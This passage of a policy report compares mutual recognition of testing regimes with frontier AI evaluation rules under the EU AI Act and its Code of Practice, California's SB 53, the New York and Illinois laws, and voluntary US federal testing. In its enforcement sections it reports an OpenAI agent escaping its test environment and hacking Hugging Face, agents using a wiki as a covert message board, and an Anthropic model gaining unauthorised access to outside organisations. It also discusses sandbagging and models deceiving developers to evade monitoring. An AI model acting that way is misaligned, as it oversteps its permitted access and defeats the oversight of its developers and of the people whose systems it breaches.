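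The FDA also lowered the legal test. The 1998 annex required the two systems to be equivalent. Under the amended annex of 2017, the EU still assesses equivalence, but the United States assesses whether an authority is "capable", meaning that it has legal powers, trained inspectors, enough money and rules against conflicts of interest. A capable authority does not have to follow the FDA's procedures.

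Finally, the FDA, which had struggled with 30 vague criteria, could build on the audits that European countries already carried out on each other's medicine inspectors. These audits used 78 indicators from an international scheme for inspectors. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe them. FDA staff did so, then reviewed each authority's laws, training records and sample reports.

The amended annex entered into force on 1 November 2017, and the FDA recognised eight countries that day. It recognised the others in batches, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Germany, one of the largest drug producers, was not recognised until 26 June 2019. Either side could have ended the deal if the assessments were incomplete on 15 July 2019, according to RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* (2019). The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last country,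 on 11 July, but only for one narrow class of ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. The FDA took five years to assess 28 countries, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

Once the US and EU had fully implemented their agreement to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, European importers could stop retesting batches of medicine made in the United States, as Brennan (2019) reported in *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections*. The agreement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Recognition was faster for animal medicines, with the FDA recognising the inspectors of 16 countries on a single day in May 2023 and those of 25 of the EU's 27 members by March 2025.

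### What recognition needs

Mutual recognition has lasted longest where the test method was stable. A 90-day rat study or a measurement of radio interference gives much the same result in any competent laboratory, and a regulator can interpret it without knowing who did the work. Security evaluations above EAL 2 depended more on the evaluator, and governments cut back recognition of them until they had agreed on specific tests. Frontier AI evaluations are even further from having agreed tests.

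Mutual recognition also requires continuing inspection of laboratories, because a laboratory can look competent for years when it isn't, as Industrial Bio-Test did. The chemicals system now has two layers of checks: national inspectors examine the laboratories, and foreign colleagues assess the inspectors. The medicines agreement progressed once the FDA could observe a similar system in Europe. Without such a system, each regulator has to assess every partner from scratch, and 15 assessments proved too many in 1998.

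Mutual recognition saves money only if both sides legally require testing. Chemical companies had to submit safety data in every large market, so recognition benefited both governments and industry. American makers of electrical goods, by contrast, did not need European tests in the first place. Most security products face no such legal requirement, only the buying rules of government agencies, which helps explain why the arrangement has remained a matter for specialists.

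Secrecy slows mutual recognition, though the chemicals system largely avoids the problem. The company owns the study and gives it to each regulator itself, so governments don't need to exchange confidential files. A medicine inspection report belongs to the regulator but contains the company's secrets, and sharing it required an act of Congress. For classified information, governments have not tried to solve the problem and have kept the right to refuse.

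Countries must keep meeting these conditions as laws change. The EU recognised Swiss certificates for medical devices until 26 May 2021, when its new device law took full effect. The two sides had not updated their agreement, partly because wider talks on their relationship had broken down. Although nothing in the dispute suggested that Swiss devices had become less safe, Swiss manufacturers immediately faced the same obligations as those in any other outside country. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) reports that a package of agreements approved for signature in February 2026 may restore recognition.

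Signed agreements are also not always fully in use. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement*, written before the agreement with the United States was complete, reports that of the EU's seven agreements on medicine inspections, only those with Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland were fully operational.

### The three dates

| Case | Publication | First legal force | Cross-border reach |
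|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | 1983 for the Orange Book, January 1996 for the Common Criteria | July 2002, when American policy required evaluated products in national security systems | May 2000, among 13 governments |
| Chemicals | May 1981 for the OECD's principles and test guidelines | June 1979, in American laboratory rules | May 1981 for OECD members, with compulsory inspections from 1989 |
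| EU–US agreement | None, as it began as a treaty | 1 December 1998 | About 2001 for telecommunications, 11 July 2019 for human medicines |

The intergovernmental arrangement for security products came before the American rule that made evaluation compulsory. Its reach is narrow because most private buyers have never had to ask for a certificate. The chemicals decision bound all OECD members on the day the council adopted it, partly because the United States and others already had laboratory rules that the common text could follow. Recognition of medicine inspections took 25 years from the start of negotiations in 1994. The second attempt took just under five years, from the invitation to observe European audits to the last recognition.

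## The European Union's rules for testing frontier models

One condition for mutual recognition, a legal duty to test, already exists for frontier AI in the European Union. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. The Act gives little detail on how to test. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. In EU product law, harmonised standards usually provide this detail, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them.

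### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU added one before the Act became law in 2024. The chapter gives all developers of these models duties on documentation and copyright, and much heavier duties to those whose models pose "systemic risk", which are in effect the frontier models. The Commission describes models with systemic risk as the most advanced of their time, or those with an equivalent impact, and says only a handful of companies make them.

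The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each do 10^15 of these a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days. The developer has to notify the Commission but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

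Training computation is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it does not show what the model can do. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and better scaffolding can add ability after training. The Commission can designate smaller models to cover that gap, but only if it notices them.

### Duties and penalties

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's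 *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that developers should evaluate a model especially before it first goes on the market, and that either they or independent outsiders may test it.

The law therefore refers to standardised protocols in a field that has hardly any. When the duty took effect, developers had no agreed method for running an uplift trial.

The Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it or have others test it. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though a recall would do little if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's weights.

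Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In most cases the AI Office talks to the company first, and the Commission can make the company's promises from those talks binding.

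### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

The AI Office chose independent experts to write a code that would turn these general duties into specific ones. The Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. That chapter has nine named authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote a 2022 forecast of the Brussels effect in AI.

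The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that build on companies' own frontier safety frameworks. Every signatory with a model covered by the chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must then decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. In the Seoul commitments, companies similarly promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain, but nobody could enforce that promise.

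The chapter is much more specific about testing than the Act is. Evaluations must be reproducible, avoid basic errors such as training the model on the test questions, and provide evidence about the model's behaviour outside the laboratory. Evaluators need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because refusals can hide what it can do. They also need enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as suitable for most methods. The company sends the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read some of the evidence themselves.

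The most demanding rule requires testers to put at least as much effort into eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it would. If the company's own risk scenario involves an attacker who can make fifty attempts at a step in a cyberattack, testing the model on that step once is not enough. Testers must also account for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, for example by fine-tuning the model.

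Many requirements call for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what developers accept as best practice. These requirements therefore become stricter as methods improve, without any change to the text. But a company and an inspector can easily disagree about what the state of the art was on a given day.

The AI Office does not approve a model before release. The company must deliver a report by the time the model goes on the market, but if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. The company must update reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

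| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

### Outside evaluators

The Code goes beyond the Act by making outside evaluation the default. A signatory must have independent evaluators test its model unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. To use the second exception, the signatory must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Evaluators may not depend financially on the signatory,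 which would probably rule out a small firm that earns most of its income from it.

After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

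Evaluators' level of access is less certain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and they propose a common scale for describing access. Samwald and colleagues do list what appropriate access can include, such as the model's reasoning traces and internal activations. But they leave the choice to the company, which has reason to allow less if it worries about leaks.

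### Who signed, and what others must show

Kroet reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies had signed the Code at the start. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai are not on the list, although Zhipu.ai had signed the Seoul commitments.

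A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows it to show compliance by "alternative adequate means", without a fixed form. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a non-signatory compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and they warn that it may get more requests for information. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Like the maker of the unusual chainsaw, a non-signatory may use its own method, but regulators still judge that method against the official text.

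### Why the Code is not a harmonised standard

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but only the standard gives a presumption of conformity.

If a cited standard required 20 business days of testing for biological risks, the authorities would have to treat a developer that tested for 20 days as compliant unless they could show otherwise. Under the Code, the same developer has good evidence in its favour, but adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and it would still have to persuade the AI Office. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission is the only enforcer and has declared the Code adequate, so it would find it awkward to fine a company for following it. The difference would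 matter more in court, or if a later Commission took a stricter view.

If the Commission requested a harmonised standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took 41 months, as it did for the first high-risk standard, the citation would come in about June 2030.

The Code also cannot spread abroad through national standards bodies and ISO, the usual route for harmonised standards. A trading partner could not treat it as an international standard under WTO law, because the AI Office chose its authors. Signatories may, however, be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics.

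The Commission has begun to treat the voluntary Code of Practice rather like legislation. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets one commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as is usual for EU law, and ends with a checklist for companies.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

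A series of incidents soon put more pressure on the office. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's deadlines. On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

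In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests followed two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

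*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that breaks out during a test before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and on that reading the breakout would fall outside the law. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to track and report incidents over a model's whole life, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. The disagreement matters for safety evaluations because most testing takes place before release.

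By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules.

### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread both through companies and through foreign legislation. They thought the effect on companies was most likely among large American technology firms whose systems the draft Act classed as high-risk. The proposal they studied had no rules for frontier models, and the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the forecast is still untested for the rules it covered. Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect can still be checked against what has happened with frontier models.

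The EU's market is large enough to matter to any developer that sells worldwide. The rules cover every company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The big American developers have stayed in the market, and most have signed the Code. A Chinese developer with most of its customers at home has less reason to comply.

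Regulatory capacity is more doubtful, because the AI Office has strong powers but few people to use them. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The policy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can draw on other bodies, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But evaluating a frontier model well takes rare skills, and developers pay far more for them than a public agency can.

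The EU's rules are strict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum far beyond current industry practice. When METR compared company policies in December 2025, those of Amazon, Cohere and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although all three companies had signed the chapter, which lets them proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Either the chapter had not yet changed what they did, or the change was in documents that only the AI Office sees. The Code requires companies to publish a summary of these documents only where that helps to manage the risks, and it may not apply to the models of all three companies.

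A developer does not avoid the Act's duties by moving abroad, because they depend on where it sells its models, not where it trains them. European users are also unlikely to leave Europe to use a chatbot. However, a developer can do its testing and riskiest internal work outside Europe, and if the Act does not cover incidents before release, its duties would not apply to that work.

Bradford's last condition, that companies cannot easily split their products by market, holds for the content of the required evaluations but not for their timing. The evaluations examine the same weights that customers use everywhere, so a separate, cheaper test for the rest of the world would be pointless. But suppose the evaluations take a month, and a month's delay would cost the developer €50 million in sales outside Europe. The developer could keep those sales by releasing the model in America immediately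 and launching in Europe a month later, after testing. The findings would still reach everyone, but too late to prevent harm from the early release.

Companies have delayed or withheld AI releases in the EU before. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after about 180 other countries and territories, because of questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models did not grant people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions that handle images. Both cases had more to do with data protection than with the Act, whose duties for these models did not yet apply. It is hard to tell how common this has become, since in September 2026 the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

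Documents are harder to split by jurisdiction, or at least less worth splitting. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework that covers both California's law and the EU Code, alongside the Preparedness Framework that it uses worldwide. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) ties its model reports, incident response and use of outside experts to the Code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* is public, and its title nearly matches the Code's name for the required model report. This is some, but not strong, evidence of a Brussels effect. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023, and the Code borrowed much from such frameworks, so the companies might have written similar documents without any European law.

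### A global floor, or rules for one market

Supporters hope that the Code will become a minimum for developers everywhere. The subtitle of *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the Code as a step towards a global standard. The speaker treats the company frameworks as versions of what the Code requires, which would mean that complying takes little extra work. Most of the leading Western developers have already promised the AI Office in writing to test to a common level. A company that failed to elicit a model's abilities fully in Europe would know that it had released the same model, with the same flaw, elsewhere.

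Other governments have done less. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses a computation threshold to trigger safety duties, but sets it at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The threshold alone is weak evidence that South Korea copied the EU, because computation is the most obvious thing to measure.

The main obstacle is the United States, where most of the leading developers are. In 2025 its government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. That August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, though he did not name the AI Act. The American government can also cut off Europeans' access to models. Cornelißen cites American blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how suddenly a model can disappear from the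 market. The Commission depends on American models and wants early access to them for its own cyber defence, so it has reason to be careful about ordering a recall.

So far the pressure has not changed the rules for general-purpose models. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the high-risk rules but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place, and enforcement began on the planned date. It is harder to predict how far the Commission will use those powers against an American company. An order to delay a release would reveal more about that than a small fine for an incomplete answer.

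For now, the argument that the EU's rules act as a minimum in other markets is strongest for the evaluations themselves, because a developer gains little by testing the same weights to two different standards. It is weaker for safeguards, release dates and access for outside researchers, which a company can vary by market.

### The three dates

The first company framework dates from September 2023, the Seoul commitments from May 2024 and the Code from 10 July 2025. The legal duty to evaluate took effect on 2 August 2025, a little under two years after the first framework, although the Commission could not enforce it for another year. The Act was a year older than the Code, so a binding law came before the common text, as it did with boilers.

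The EU's testing rules cannot yet be said to have spread to other countries' laws. They bind foreign developers that serve Europeans, as the GDPR bound foreign companies that did so when it began to apply in May 2018. But more than 120 countries had privacy laws by then, and far fewer now require anyone to evaluate a frontier model.

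## American state laws and federal voluntary testing of frontier models

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, without specifying which evaluations to run. The federal government has designed its own evaluations, but the state laws do not require them and developers can decline to take part.

### From a veto to SB 53

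California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI texts, credits the report with proposing outside evaluations and whistleblower protections.

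Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote the lighter SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, in which the legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but complained that not all of them reported enough.

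The law therefore made an existing practice compulsory and added little that companies were not already doing. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, with the strictest bills failing and those close to industry practice passing.

### Who has to do what

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

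The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states have kept its threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about 15 more above the European threshold, according to CSIS. These counts are estimates because developers seldom publish their training computation. They also leave out trained but unreleased models, which the California law covers.

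A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. This reporting duty covers unreleased models, while lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act does.

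The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

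SB 53 does not prescribe any evaluation. A developer that tests its model once on each dangerous task, without trying to draw out the model's full ability, can comply if it describes that method truthfully in its framework and follows it.

### The clause on standards

The first item on the law's list requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This resembles incorporation by reference, but the California clause names no document, publisher or edition. Kentucky's boiler rule, by contrast, names the 2025 edition of a particular inspection code, so an inspector can check a boiler against it. Under the California law, the developer decides what to incorporate, and one that takes very little from any standard can comply by saying so.

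The clause has more force because developers must also follow their frameworks. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that testers will have 20 business days with each new model, the period that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. If the testers get only five, California's attorney general can sue. By writing the period into its framework, the developer has made a voluntary European recommendation enforceable against itself in California.

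The company can also remove the commitment later, or cut the period to five days, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. American courts have often objected to laws that let private bodies change the rules for everyone, as they did with the coal producers in 1936. Here each company changes only its own obligations, which is less troubling legally but gives it a reason to promise little.

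SB 53's incident-reporting rules come closer to true incorporation by reference. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's reporting rules. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. Because guidance documents are normally not binding, the state could turn a voluntary federal text into a legal duty for the companies that choose it. New York's regulator can approve federal rules in a similar way, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

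As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* shielded developers from liability for mass harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published safety documents and followed them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by letting a US federal agency test its models. Illinois enacted a different bill in July 2026, which does not mention the European code.

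### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the first version. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

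Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that lists the same ten subjects for a framework as California's, in almost the same words, including the clause on standards.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
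| Serious incidents reported within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could in principle add detail about testing without new legislation.

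Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the law and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. A developer's framework will then be much closer to a shipping company's safety management system, which outside auditors certify.

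The audit covers compliance with the law rather than the safety of the model, so an auditor could find that a developer had faithfully carried out a weak set of tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but auditors of frontier models do not yet have their own.

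From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the law's running costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement somewhat resembles a licence, but it does not depend on any test result, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

These laws resemble the EU's Code of Practice, possibly because of a Brussels effect, but CSIS thinks the texts developed together, with many of the same people and companies involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and Newsom's expert report. The dates fit this explanation, since American companies published frameworks and Biden set his threshold before the EU finished its Act. European law may still have influenced the details.

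### Checking what companies report

Critics of SB 53 usually object that the state depends on companies to describe their own conduct. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, suspicion and whistleblowers. The law does help whistleblowers by banning retaliation against employees who work on serious risks and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel.

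Penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large, and 0.005% of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion. If a month's delay to finish testing would cost $50 million in sales, a developer that breaks its own framework to release on time risks far less than it gains, unless the state can prove many violations or customers react badly. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

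*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the disclosures being good enough to inform later rules.

The definition of a reportable incident is one weak point. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, so that incident probably did not meet the definition unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way. The EU's code, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

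In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an essay by the company's head of global affairs, describes a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model has circumvented during development or evaluation, if the model materially accessed, changed or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This duty would cover a case like Hugging Face's.

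*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer and published in November 2026, examined how California should carry out SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence: companies design their own risk management and disclose the results, and the state checks their claims. They conclude that California needs stronger evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also expect early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports officials examine first, to shape the system for years. One co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which illustrates how small the circle of experts is.

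By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents, without naming companies. By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers, and it must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law.

California's legislature had meanwhile passed more bills. Four were on their way to Newsom when Lehane endorsed them on 9 September 2026:

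- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency.
- AB 1864 would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards, which is much closer to true incorporation by reference than anything in SB 53 itself.
- SB 1119 would require risk assessments and audits of companion chatbots for children.

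California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address who is competent to audit, which Illinois left open, but they do not settle what a good evaluation consists of. The state's lawmakers want mandatory audits but are still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Federal testing by agreement

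The federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements it tests models before release, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. It also works with institutes abroad.

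In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software flaws in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the government was studying an order under which models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", as quoted by CSIS.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how it works:

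1. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects military networks, had 60 days to design classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities.
2. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting three other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
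4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of important systems can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can skip all five steps and release its model. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 4 August 2026), a White House official said that the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on next steps had begun.

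But the government has other powers over developers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not American citizens from using Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test when the government can cut off its foreign customers. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice, so a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation.

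The federal benchmarks test only hacking, not whether a model helps people make biological weapons or evades its developer's control, both of which the state laws name. CAISI tests more widely, but also only by agreement with developers. An American developer is therefore legally required to write about its own evaluations but can choose whether to take the government's tests, and a bad result in either does not by itself stop a release.

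### Why secret benchmarks are hard to copy

There are good reasons to classify a hacking test, since a published one lets developers train their models on the questions and might show foreign governments which flaws American agencies know about.

Earlier standards all spread across borders through texts that outsiders could read. A bank supervisor in Singapore, for example, could apply the Basel ratio from a short public document. Other governments cannot apply the NSA's benchmarks this way because they cannot read them. They could write their own tests without knowing whether those measure the same thing, or accept the NSA's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

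The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will meet the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. A French or Korean developer would also have to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, which its own government might not allow. The firm warns that this could separate the American AI industry from foreign ones.

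Governments have handled partly secret tests before. For some smart cards, European countries accept each other's certificates because their laboratories share detailed attack methods. Close American allies that already exchange intelligence with the NSA might reach a similar arrangement for AI. China is unlikely to, and most other countries with data centres or AI companies have no such relationship with the agency. Publishing the procedure and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret would let other countries copy at least the method, though attackers could learn something from the pass mark alone.

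### What Congress could require

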